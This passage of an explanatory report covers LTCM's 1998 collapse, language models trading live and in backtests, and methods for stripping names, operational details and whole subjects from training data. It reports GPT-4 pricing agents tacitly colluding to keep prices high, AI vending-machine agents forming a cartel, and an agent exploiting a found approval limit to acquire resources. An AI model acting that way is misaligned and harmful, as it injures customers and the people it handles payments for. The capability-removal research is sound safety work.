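LTCM knew that a rush to safety could happen and that the fund would lose money in one. Several partners whom MacKenzie interviewed had assumed that other traders would buy as the price gaps widened, limiting the losses, as finance theory predicts. But in August 1998 the other traders were selling, for reasons the fund could not have learned from a textbook.

The fund did not know exactly who else held its trades. In July, Salomon Brothers' new owner closed the bank's American arbitrage desk, which had many of the same positions. The department assigned to sell them wasn't accountable for the losses, so it sold quickly.

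The fund also couldn't predict how others holding the same positions would behave under pressure. A large British bank had taken one of these positions and would probably have made money by holding it to the end. But its senior managers weren't used to this kind of trading and ordered their staff to close the position.

The timing of the lenders' withdrawal was partly an accident. On 2 September Meriwether sent investors a private letter about the August loss, and according to Merton it was on the internet five minutes later. LTCM's trading partners could demand more collateral whenever prices moved against the fund. Because hardly anyone was trading, they had some choice in setting those prices, and they set them on the assumption that LTCM would fail. This cost the fund about $1 billion on its stock-index options alone.

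Much of this is local knowledge in Hayek's sense, scattered among people with no reason to share it. Some of it didn't exist yet when LTCM made its trades. The British managers had not yet decided to sell, so even someone in their office could only have guessed that they would.

### Competing explanations of the collapse

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, argues that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on short-term history and concentrated its bets. *Risk Budgeting*, a textbook that cites Jorion, reports that LTCM disclosed to investors a standard deviation of $45 million a day and $206 million a month. The August loss of $1.8 billion was almost nine times the monthly figure. If monthly results followed a bell curve, nobody should expect a loss that size even once in the age of the universe, so the estimate must have been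 badly wrong.

The monthly figure equals the daily one multiplied by the square root of 21, because a month has about 21 trading days. This calculation is valid only if a loss today doesn't make a loss tomorrow more likely, so it fails when losses force traders to sell and the sales cause further losses.

MacKenzie thinks the fund was more careful than this suggests. Over five years, the correlations between its various positions had been about 0.1 or lower, and it used about 0.3 in its risk calculations to be safe. During the crisis they jumped to around 0.7. The effect is easy to calculate for a portfolio of n equally large, equally risky positions. If every pair has correlation ρ, the portfolio's volatility as a share of a single position's volatility is

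√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

LTCM had thirteen major positions. If they were equally risky and every pair had the same correlation, the portfolio's standard deviation would be 41 per cent of the sum of the positions' standard deviations at a correlation of 0.1, 59 per cent at 0.3 and 85 per cent at 0.7. The portfolio's risk therefore more than doubles as the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.7, even if no single trade becomes riskier.

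MacKenzie attributes the jump to imitation. LTCM's profits had led banks and other hedge funds to copy its methods, and many arrived at the same trades. Together they held what he calls a "superportfolio", so when some of the holders had to sell, trades with no economic connection began to lose money at the same time.

MacKenzie's best evidence comes from swap spreads, the gap between the fixed rate on an interest-rate swap (a contract to exchange one stream of interest payments for another) and the yield on a similar government bond. A rush to safety should widen this gap everywhere. Between early summer and September it widened by 0.40 percentage points in Britain and 0.23 in the United States, where LTCM had bet on it narrowing. In France, where LTCM had bet on it widening, it widened by only 0.06. The contrast is weaker in proportional terms, since the British gap grew by 77 per cent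 and the French one by 35 per cent. The price data also came from the firm that succeeded LTCM, and the former partners he interviewed had an obvious interest in an explanation that didn't make them look reckless.

A third explanation was in print before the collapse. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, pointed out that arbitrageurs, who trade on gaps between similar prices, mostly use other people's money. Their investors can't tell whether a loss comes from bad luck or incompetence, so they may reasonably withdraw money after a loss, which is just when the gap is widest and the trade most attractive. In the simplest version of the model, a fund that starts with F₁ and earns a gross return of x on it has this much left to invest:

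F₂ = F₁ × (a × x + 1 − a)

Here a measures how strongly investors react to the fund's results. If a is 1, they neither add nor withdraw money. If a is 3 and the fund loses 10 per cent (x = 0.9), investors withdraw another 20 per cent of the original sum, leaving the fund with 70 per cent.

LTCM had partly protected itself against this by requiring its investors to commit their money for at least three years. But it couldn't make its trading partners be patient, and most other funds with the same trades had no such protection.

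These explanations fit together fairly well. Shleifer and Vishny explain why holders of a good trade might sell it, MacKenzie explains why so many had the same trades, and Jorion explains why LTCM had too little capital to wait for the trades to pay off. They differ most on whether better measurement would have helped. Jorion's criticism implies that a longer price history would have given a more accurate warning. If MacKenzie is right, a longer history might not have helped, because the crowd of imitators was new and had barely affected past prices.

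Researchers also disagree about whether measuring risk made the 1998 crisis worse. Many banks capped each trading desk's value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose in bad conditions, and a desk that reached its limit had to sell. MacKenzie suspects that these limits added to the selling, while Jorion, in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, defends the method against the backlash that followed 1998.

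### The fund's knowledge of its markets

The collapse does not show that financial theory is worthless. By MacKenzie's figures, a dollar invested when the fund opened was worth about $2.40 after fees by the end of 1996.

The partners also knew how real markets worked. Meriwether wouldn't make a trade until he was satisfied that he knew why the price gap existed, and he considered experience of the market's institutions more important than mathematics. At Salomon, his group spent a lot of time with the staff who arranged loans against bonds, a job that one partner compared to a clerk's. For trading in Japan, Salomon recruited people who had grown up there, because the price gaps often came from tax rules and regulations that outsiders struggled to understand. The group's early models were often simpler than the ones its members had used as academics.

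More facts might not have saved LTCM. If it had learned in June that dozens of rivals held its trades, it could have started selling. But the President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that LTCM had well over 10 per cent of all outstanding contracts in a few futures markets, so its own sales might have started the collapse. Facts about its positions were more useful to its opponents. MacKenzie cites an analysis of trading records from the Chicago Board of Trade, where LTCM needed to buy bond futures to close its short positions. Other traders in the pit seem to have anticipated these orders and bought a minute or two before the fund's broker did, which required very little theory to do profitably.

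### Language models in live trading

Today's language models were trained on most of the theory that LTCM used and on many accounts of its collapse. In Alpha Arena, a competition run by the research company Nof1 in October and November 2025, six of them traded cryptocurrencies with real money. Each had $10,000 to trade for two weeks (Malik 2025, *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*). The models received current and past prices, trading volumes and some standard indicators calculated from them (Nof1, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*). ForkLog (2025) gives the final balances.

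| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about 30 per cent of their money, and four of the six ended with less than they started with. Two weeks is far too short to show that the winner had any skill. In the next round Grok 4.2 made 12 per cent, although its predecessor had nearly come last. ForkLog reports that Grok 4.2 was the only model in profit by 8 December.

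### Backtests, fees and memory

A backtest, which applies a strategy to past prices, can cover a much longer period. But in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed published backtests and found that they can make a strategy look better than it is. Several covered less than a year and fewer than ten companies, often well-known successes such as Tesla and Amazon. Almost any strategy that buys shares will do well when tested on winners chosen in hindsight.

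Li and colleagues built a stricter test called FINSABER. It includes companies that later disappeared from the stock market, gives each strategy only the news and company filings available at the time, and charges a commission of at least $0.99 per order. At that minimum, placing one order every trading day would cost about $250 a year, a quarter of a $1,000 account. Someone who buys and holds pays the commission once.

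They first reran two published systems, FinMem and FinAgent, in which a language model decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. The table shows total returns for the six months to April 2023, a period for which the FinMem paper had reported good results.

| Share | Buy and hold | FinMem, as first reported | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | FinAgent, run with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
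| Tesla | −20% | +62% | +5% | +27% |
| Netflix | +43% | +36% | +16% | +26% |
| Amazon | −13% | +5% | −20% | +4% |
| Microsoft | +21% | +23% | +13% | +5% |
| Average | +8% | +32% | +4% | +16% |

FinMem's advantage disappeared in the rerun, which wasn't an exact replication because earlier studies had left out details such as their trading costs. FinAgent still beat buying and holding on average, but only because of Tesla. Excluding Tesla, buying and holding returned 17 per cent and FinAgent 12 per cent. When Li and colleagues extended the test to two decades and more than a hundred shares, the advantages reported for language models shrank sharply or vanished. The models were too cautious when the market rose and took heavy losses when it fell.

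Contamination is also a problem for backtests. GPT-4o's training data runs into 2023, so the model had probably read about Tesla's fall in late 2022 before it "predicted" the price. Restricting the news in its prompt to what was available at the time doesn't remove what it remembers. Contamination should have helped the models in FINSABER, which makes their poor results more convincing. Good backtest results are harder to interpret, and a live competition such as Alpha Arena avoids the problem.

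GPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards, and newer ones may trade better. But there is reason to expect general theory to earn little in a busy market, however well a system understands it, because other traders have read the same textbooks and can see the same prices. Any opportunity that follows from these alone has probably gone. A flawed smart contract is easier to exploit because the flaw remains available until somebody uses it.

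### Pricing agents that charge more than the competitive price

AI systems have been more successful at setting prices for goods. Suppose two shops buy the same item for $1 and sell it to 100 customers a day, who will pay up to $2. If the shops keep undercutting each other, the price falls towards $1 and neither makes much profit. If both charge $2 and split the customers, each makes $50 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $1.90 takes every customer and makes $90 a day, but only until the other shop responds. If the response is a lasting price war, the shop gains $40 once and loses about $50 on every later day. Two patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without discussing them.

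In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave this kind of decision to GPT-4 agents in a simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for later rounds. Nobody told the agents to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level, which harmed customers. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose above that level. The agents' written plans suggested that they avoided price cuts partly to avoid a price war.

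GPT-4 was trained on plenty of economics, so this experiment can't show whether the theory was necessary. An earlier experiment suggests it wasn't. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues used simple programs that learned by trial and error and had no knowledge of economics or language. These programs also learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them. But they needed hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds, while the GPT-4 agents needed a few hundred at most. General knowledge may have saved the GPT-4 agents much of that practice, which matters in a real market, where each round takes time and mistakes cost money.

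A pricing agent can manage with so few facts because it learns the important one, how its rival responds, each time it changes its price. LTCM could not learn beforehand how a crowd of indebted traders would behave in a panic, because it could observe this only by being in one.

Collusion can also appear in financial markets if the traders are few and meet repeatedly. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated trading programs that learned by trial and error. Without any agreement or communication, the programs came to earn more than competition would allow. The simulated markets were small, and in a real one a new competitor could enter and undercut everybody. However, agents that can talk to each other may be able to collude without a slow learning process. Futurism reported that AI systems running rival vending machines in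 a simulation formed a cartel after being told to maximise their profits.

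## Removing names and operational details from training data

A developer who thinks that particulars, such as LTCM's positions, are the dangerous part of institutional knowledge can try to strip them from the training text and leave the textbooks and statutes alone. The work has four steps:

1. Detect names, addresses, account numbers and other identifiers.
2. Decide which of them to remove.
3. Delete them, mask them with a label, or replace them with invented ones.
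4. Train the model and test what it still knows.

Most tools for removing names and operational details from training data were designed to protect privacy, so they find a person's phone number much more easily than a clerk's approval limit.

### Detecting the details

A pattern rule searches for a fixed form, such as the @ sign in an email address or ten digits that satisfy a bank's check formula. It can't find names, which have no fixed form. An entity recogniser is a model trained on labelled examples to use the surrounding words, so it can label "Jordan" as a person in one sentence and a country in the next.

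OpenAI (2026) has released a small recogniser called Privacy Filter, which developers can use to clean training text. OpenAI says its goal is "for models to learn about the world, not about private individuals". The filter labels eight kinds of detail: names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In the table, low recall means missed details and low precision means false alarms.

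| Test text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text in six languages | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| Passwords and keys in program code | 96.5% | 75.0% |
| Synthetic legal and medical questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same, after further training on a tenth of that test's training data | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Short examples with a clue before the detail | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Similar examples with no clue | 58.4% | 81.6% |

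The last two rows show how much the filter depends on context. It caught 92 per cent of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "this is my home landline number", but only 32 per cent of those that stood alone, so a spreadsheet of bare numbers would be hard to filter.

A good average score can also hide kinds of personal detail that a detector misses entirely. *PIIBench* (2026) combines ten datasets covering 48 kinds of personal detail. The best detector tested, Presidio, scored below 0.14 on a scale where 1 means perfect recall and precision, and it found no examples of most kinds. According to *REDACT* (2026), earlier public benchmarks did not record whether a text disclosed a detail or only mentioned a hypothetical one.

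### Deciding what counts

The filter's precision on legal and medical questions is low partly because that dataset marks only details about the person asking the question for removal. Flagging anyone else's name therefore counted as a false positive.

The disagreement is much larger for operational facts. Of the details the Bangladesh Bank thieves used, Privacy Filter would look for the staff email addresses and account numbers, but it has no category for the name of an intermediary bank or the hours when nobody reads the inbox. A developer can add categories only by training the filter further, and many operational facts have no distinctive form to learn. For example, an approval limit looks the same as a sum of money in a textbook exercise.

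### One paragraph, three treatments

This example uses an invented paragraph from a water company's files. It assumes that the developer has added company names to the list and that the detector catches everything on it.

| Treatment | Text |
|---|---|
| None | Dana Okafor, deputy treasurer of Harwick Water, must countersign payments above $25,000. Tom Reyes signs for her on Fridays. On 3 March Okafor approved $24,800 to Lindqvist Pumps, account 4471882015, for repairs to the county's only tidal lock. |
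| Deletion | , deputy treasurer of, must countersign payments above $25,000. signs for her on Fridays. On approved $24,800 to, account, for repairs to the county's only tidal lock. |
| Masking | PERSON, deputy treasurer of COMPANY, must countersign payments above $25,000. PERSON signs for her on Fridays. On DATE PERSON approved $24,800 to COMPANY, account NUMBER, for repairs to the county's only tidal lock. |
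| Replacement | Maria Lund, deputy treasurer of Calder Water, must countersign payments above $25,000. Ian Pike signs for her on Fridays. On 9 June Lund approved $24,800 to Benton Valves, account 9036617248, for repairs to the county's only tidal lock. |

None of the three versions contains the account number, and because the number is random, a reader can't infer it from the remaining text. But all three keep the approval limit, the Friday arrangement, the payment just below the limit, and the tidal lock. If few counties have a tidal lock, a reader can find out who operates this one, and then who the operator's deputy treasurer is.

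Deleting names leaves broken sentences. If names are masked with the same label, the reader can't tell whether the treasurer or her stand-in approved the payment, though numbered labels (PERSON 1, PERSON 2) would fix that. Replacing names with invented ones keeps the text natural and helps hide real names that the detector missed, because they look just like the invented ones. However, it also fills the training data with false statements, some of which may be about real people who share an invented name.

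The developer also has to choose how consistent the replacements should be. If Okafor becomes Maria Lund throughout the corpus, the model can assemble a full profile of Lund, and a single document that reveals her identity links the whole profile to Okafor. Giving her a new name in every document prevents this, but the model can then no longer follow one company's accounts from year to year.

### What a 1 per cent miss rate leaves

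*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model whose training data came from a corpus of 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If a corpus of this size had one sensitive detail in every thousand tokens, it would contain 13 billion sensitive details. A detector that missed 1 per cent would leave 130 million. Privacy Filter would leave about 250 million at its best recall in the table, 98.1 per cent, and more than 5 billion at its recall without clues.

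A filter is unlikely to remove every copy of a detail that is repeated many times in the training data. If the filter has a 1 per cent chance of missing each copy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n copies survives is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1 per cent for a single copy, 63 per cent for a hundred, and practically certain for a thousand, of which about ten would remain. Real misses aren't independent. The filter may miss an unusual number format every time, leaving every copy of that detail in the data.

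### How models learn rare facts

A model doesn't necessarily learn every detail left in its training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000.

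To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the original model had hardly learned those answers either. Deleting every relevant document for 100 questions in each range of document counts removed about 30 per cent of the corpus.

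Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the scores roughly followed

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 for climate change (about 1.2 million works) and 0.15 for preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). At 405 billion parameters, the scores rise to 0.81 and 0.35.

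By the same formula, a model ten times larger does as well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer works as the smaller model does on the original topic. So as models grow, they know rarer and rarer facts. But even the largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored much lower on rural dropout (0.43) than on climate change (0.90). The formula explains only about 60 per cent of the variation, and it comes from comparing existing models, which differ in more than size.

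A low score may also mean that the model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They treated a model's ability to complete the original passage as a sign that it had stored the fact, then tested recall with ordinary questions that didn't include the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but couldn't recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Most of the gap between popular and obscure facts was in recall. By reasoning first, the models recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly.

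This qualifies the earlier results but doesn't overturn them for operational facts. Even an obscure Wikipedia article has many copies online, whereas a water company's memo may have only one. When a detail appears only once, a filter removes something the model would barely have learned. Filters probably make the most difference to details with hundreds or thousands of copies, by reducing them to a handful.

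### Testing the trained model

A developer can't list every specific fact in a corpus and ask a model about each. A practical alternative is to plant invented facts. To study memorisation, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, added made-up biographies, court cases and other texts to a training corpus, in 0 to 256 copies each. They also trained matching models without the additions for comparison.

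"Hubble: a Model Suite to Advance the Study of LLM Memorization" reports that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. A model memorises a password that appears once in a smaller corpus better than the same password in a larger one. Models could also forget material that appeared only early in training. A developer could add invented approval limits to the training data before running the filter, then check which of them the finished model knows.

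The test questions should vary. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest testing the model with and without reasoning, and asking each question both on its own and with the text that originally surrounded the fact. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't always give consistent answers when a question uses another name for the same thing, so a model that can't answer questions about "Harwick Water" may still answer some about "the Harwick utility".

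### Differentially private training

Differential privacy leaves the text as it is and limits how much any one training example can influence the model. It is the closest existing technique to learning patterns without particulars. In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and works out how to adjust the model's parameters to predict them better. The private version works like this:

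1. Work out separately the adjustment that each example calls for.
2. Shrink any adjustment above a fixed size, so that no single example has a large effect.
3. Add the adjustments together, along with random noise.
4. Apply the noisy total and go on to the next batch.

When thousands of training examples produce the same adjustment, their effects add up and stand out from the noise, but an adjustment produced by only one example is too small to distinguish from it.

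Let M be the training procedure, D the training data, and D′ the same data with one example blanked out. The guarantee is that for any set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

and likewise with D and D′ exchanged. The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can tell from the model whether the example was there.

Google trained its billion-parameter model VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a random ten-digit account number appears in only one training example. A model that never saw that example would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing the number. Training on the example can raise that chance to at most e² (about 7.4) times its original value plus δ, or about 8.5 in 10 billion.

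### Why VaultGemma does not protect repeated facts

For VaultGemma, one example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is several hundred words. If the account number appears in k sequences, the bound has to cover all of them together, and the multiplier grows from e² to e²ᵏ. It is about 22,000 for five sequences and over 20 billion for twelve. With a multiplier that large, the guarantee would hold even if the model were certain to recall the number.

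A fact can reach that point with fewer than twelve separate sources. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues state that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate. In *VaultGemma*, a blog post about the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say informally that the model essentially doesn't know a fact from a single sequence but can generally provide one found in many.

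Google gave VaultGemma 50-token openings from about a million training samples and found no case in which it continued with the original text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public training corpus. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them word for word, compared with 10.9 per cent for an ordinary Gemma 2 model with about twice as many parameters. In one example, VaultGemma completed a 40-character code from its first half, which nobody could have done from general knowledge.

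Differential privacy filters facts by how often they appear in the training data, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are. A model trained this way still learns about supply and demand because thousands of documents explain it. But the model also learns an intermediary bank's name if enough websites print it, and doesn't learn a harmless by-law that one town published once.

A larger unit of protection would help. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data together where it is clear which data belongs to whom. A developer might similarly treat every document about one company as a single example. This would be difficult with web text, since a news story about a takeover is about at least two companies.

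### The cost in capability

The noise also damages what the developer wants to keep. The scores below are percentages. Random guessing would get about 25 on the first two tests and close to 0 on the third.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Plausible continuations of everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
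| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Compared with Gemma 3, VaultGemma lost the largest share of its score on trivia, as expected from a method that suppresses particulars. But it also lost more than half of the margin over guessing on questions about everyday scenes, which depend on general patterns. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so private training may not account for the whole gap. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

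When VaultGemma hadn't learned a fact, it also tended to make something up instead of leaving a gap. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and checked their claims against the original articles. On scientific topics, the originals supported 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3's. GPT-2, which predates those articles, scored 39.1 per cent.

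Ramesh and colleagues also taught invented facts to a small model, repeating each up to 60 times in every pass through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and at 13 or below it learned none. VaultGemma learned some facts even at the stricter value of 2, probably because its enormous batches reduce the effect of the noise, so these thresholds don't carry over to large models. The results still show that useful facts are lost along with sensitive ones.

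### Removing an entity after training

If a model has already learned about Harwick Water, retraining it from scratch on cleaner text would be expensive. Unlearning methods instead alter the trained model. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make chosen passages less likely. *Opt-Out* (2024) notes that this often badly damaged the whole model, especially as the number of passages grew, and that later methods added safeguards.

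Making a model forget a passage is easier than making it forget everything about an entity. The developer has to supply a forget set, a list of texts or statements to remove, but nobody knows everything that a model has learned about Harwick Water. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) avoided this problem in experiments by teaching models about invented entities, so that the full list of facts was available for comparison. It found that existing methods struggled to remove knowledge beyond the forget set. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reviews later work and reports that results still depend heavily on the quality of the forget set.

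*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a model forget an entity by editing its parameters directly. The paper reports more thorough forgetting than earlier methods on two standard tests, with only tens of selected prompts per entity. That would be practical for a few sensitive targets, but a developer can't prepare prompts for every company in the world.

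There is little direct evidence on how well entity unlearning survives further training. The knowledge could return if new training text mentions the entity again, so the developer would have to filter every later dataset too. It could also return if the unlearning blocked recall but left the fact stored, because a little related training might then restore access. Calderon and colleagues' results make this a reasonable worry, since they show that ordinary models store many facts they can't readily produce. A developer could test for this by training the unlearned model on a few harmless facts about Harwick Water and then asking it about the approval limit.

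### Where names carry meaning

Some legitimate work requires names and other specific details. American lawyers refer to precedents by the names of the parties, and masking names turns Gregory v. Helvering and thousands of other rulings into PERSON v. PERSON. It also hides that Helvering headed the tax authority, which a reader needs to know to follow the dispute. A model trained on such text might learn the business-purpose doctrine but not which case it came from.

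The same problem arises with company accounts. The analyst who estimated the tractor maker's profits had to recognise that a newsletter and a repair manual described the same gearbox. A filter that masked the model number would block her lawful research as much as a thief's. OpenAI cautions that in legal and financial work, removing too much can deprive users of the context they need for review and auditing.

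Masking doesn't reliably prevent identification. In the experiments on Reddit comments described earlier, GPT-4 still inferred more than half of the users' locations after a commercial tool had removed the explicit details. In the Harwick paragraph, the tidal lock would similarly let a model infer the location.

### Facts that arrive in the prompt

These methods control what a model learns in training, but they don't limit what somebody later puts in its prompt or what an AI agent finds for itself. Kandpal and colleagues recommended having models look up documents to answer questions about rare facts, because a model given the right document depends much less on having seen the answer in training.

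A model can use names and operational details that were removed from its training data if it finds them while working. This helps an honest user, but it helps a plan to acquire resources equally well. A model that has never encountered Dana Okafor can read her name in an email, see from the payment records that she countersigns payments above $25,000, and use its general knowledge of office procedure to work out what to do on a Friday. Developers can also run a detector over prompts and search results. But an agent whose job is to pay Lindqvist Pumps needs the account number, so a filter that masked it would stop the payment.

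## Removing general economics and law from training data

An AI agent that finds a clerk's approval limit in an email can use it only if it understands what approval limits are for. A developer could try to remove that understanding by filtering all economics and law out of the training text. Researchers have done this with medicine and parts of biology, and those experiments are the best available guide to what would happen.

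### How to filter out a subject

The work has five steps:

1. Define a forget domain, the knowledge that the filter should remove, and a retain domain, the knowledge that it should preserve.
2. Label some sample text and use it to train a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a passage is to belong to the forget domain.
3. Choose a threshold. A low one catches more of the forget domain but also discards more harmless text.
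4. Remove everything that scores above the threshold, either as whole documents or as single tokens.
5. Train a new model on what remains, and test it on both domains alongside a model trained on everything.

The first step, defining which text to remove, is difficult. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine and keep biology. They counted virology, neurology and human physiology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or childcare. They based this division mostly on the topics in the medical exams they planned to use as tests. A developer could similarly use the bar exam to define law, but no bar exam covers how a purchasing department works.

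### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Their classifier found at least one medical token in about 77 per cent of the documents. Their document filter flagged 18 per cent of documents, and about half the text in those wasn't medical.

Filtering single tokens avoids this waste, but nobody can label millions of words by hand. The researchers used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, and picked out 600 that respond to medical content. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the marks to neighbouring words, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counts as medical. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on the full corpus. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each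 token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

In one version of token filtering, the model still reads the medical words but doesn't learn to predict them. The stronger version, token removal, also replaces the words with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. They measured each filtered model's loss on medical text, which is high when a model predicts the next token badly. Then they estimated how much computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

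slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an ordinary model needs for the same loss

For the largest models, token removal caused a slowdown of over 7,000-fold, meaning that the model predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold.

A 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine raises the model's loss there by much less than 7,000 times, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, roughly in proportion to C^(−α) for compute C. If α were 0.05 (an invented value), a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56 per cent higher than the ordinary model's, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss 19 per cent higher. The 7,000-fold figure is also rather uncertain. The smallest model in the main series used about a 900th of the largest one's compute, so the researchers probably had to extend the ordinary models'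 curve to models smaller than those they trained.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. On health questions that people commonly search for, answers after token filtering were correct 10 or 20 times less often (the paper gives both figures). One model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Another model's answer to a question about how to tell a cold from Covid described a cold as a lack of heat.

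Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A large enough model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and a narrower forget domain. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons while keeping the biology that schools and colleges teach.

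Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for technical terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 scientific papers. About 92 per cent of documents passed. A classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the main training set.

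The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the weapons-related questions, their scores fell to the level of chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare the answers, perhaps because they had learned how to take multiple-choice tests. On the original version of the weapons-related test, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing.

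The ignorance also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much of an obstacle, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That difficulty would not stop someone from retraining a model on economics or law, because any library has the textbooks.

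Filtering did not stop the models from using information in their prompts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, stopped the models from using the abstracts until the researchers also fine-tuned them.

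Someone could similarly paste a statute into the prompt of a model that was never trained on law. But O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Their test shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a text it is given, but planning a lawsuit from a page about injunctions requires far more background.

### Confining a subject to a removable part

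Filtering needs a separate training run for each combination of subjects a developer wants to offer. Knowledge localization instead trains one model so that a subject ends up in a marked part, which the developer can remove.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a model for biology and trained the model on Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved part. They switched that part off for some of the other text, so the rest of the model had to learn to work without it. Most text had no special treatment. But in an experiment where Spanish was the subject to be removed, Spanish text that the labelling missed still mainly changed the reserved part once that part had begun to specialise.

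The study compared localization with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The strict filter removed more of the model's knowledge of biology, which suggests that the model had been learning biology from articles on neighbouring subjects, but it also removed more knowledge of those subjects. Localization removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one, but it used about 5 per cent more compute. The model had only 254 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large models.

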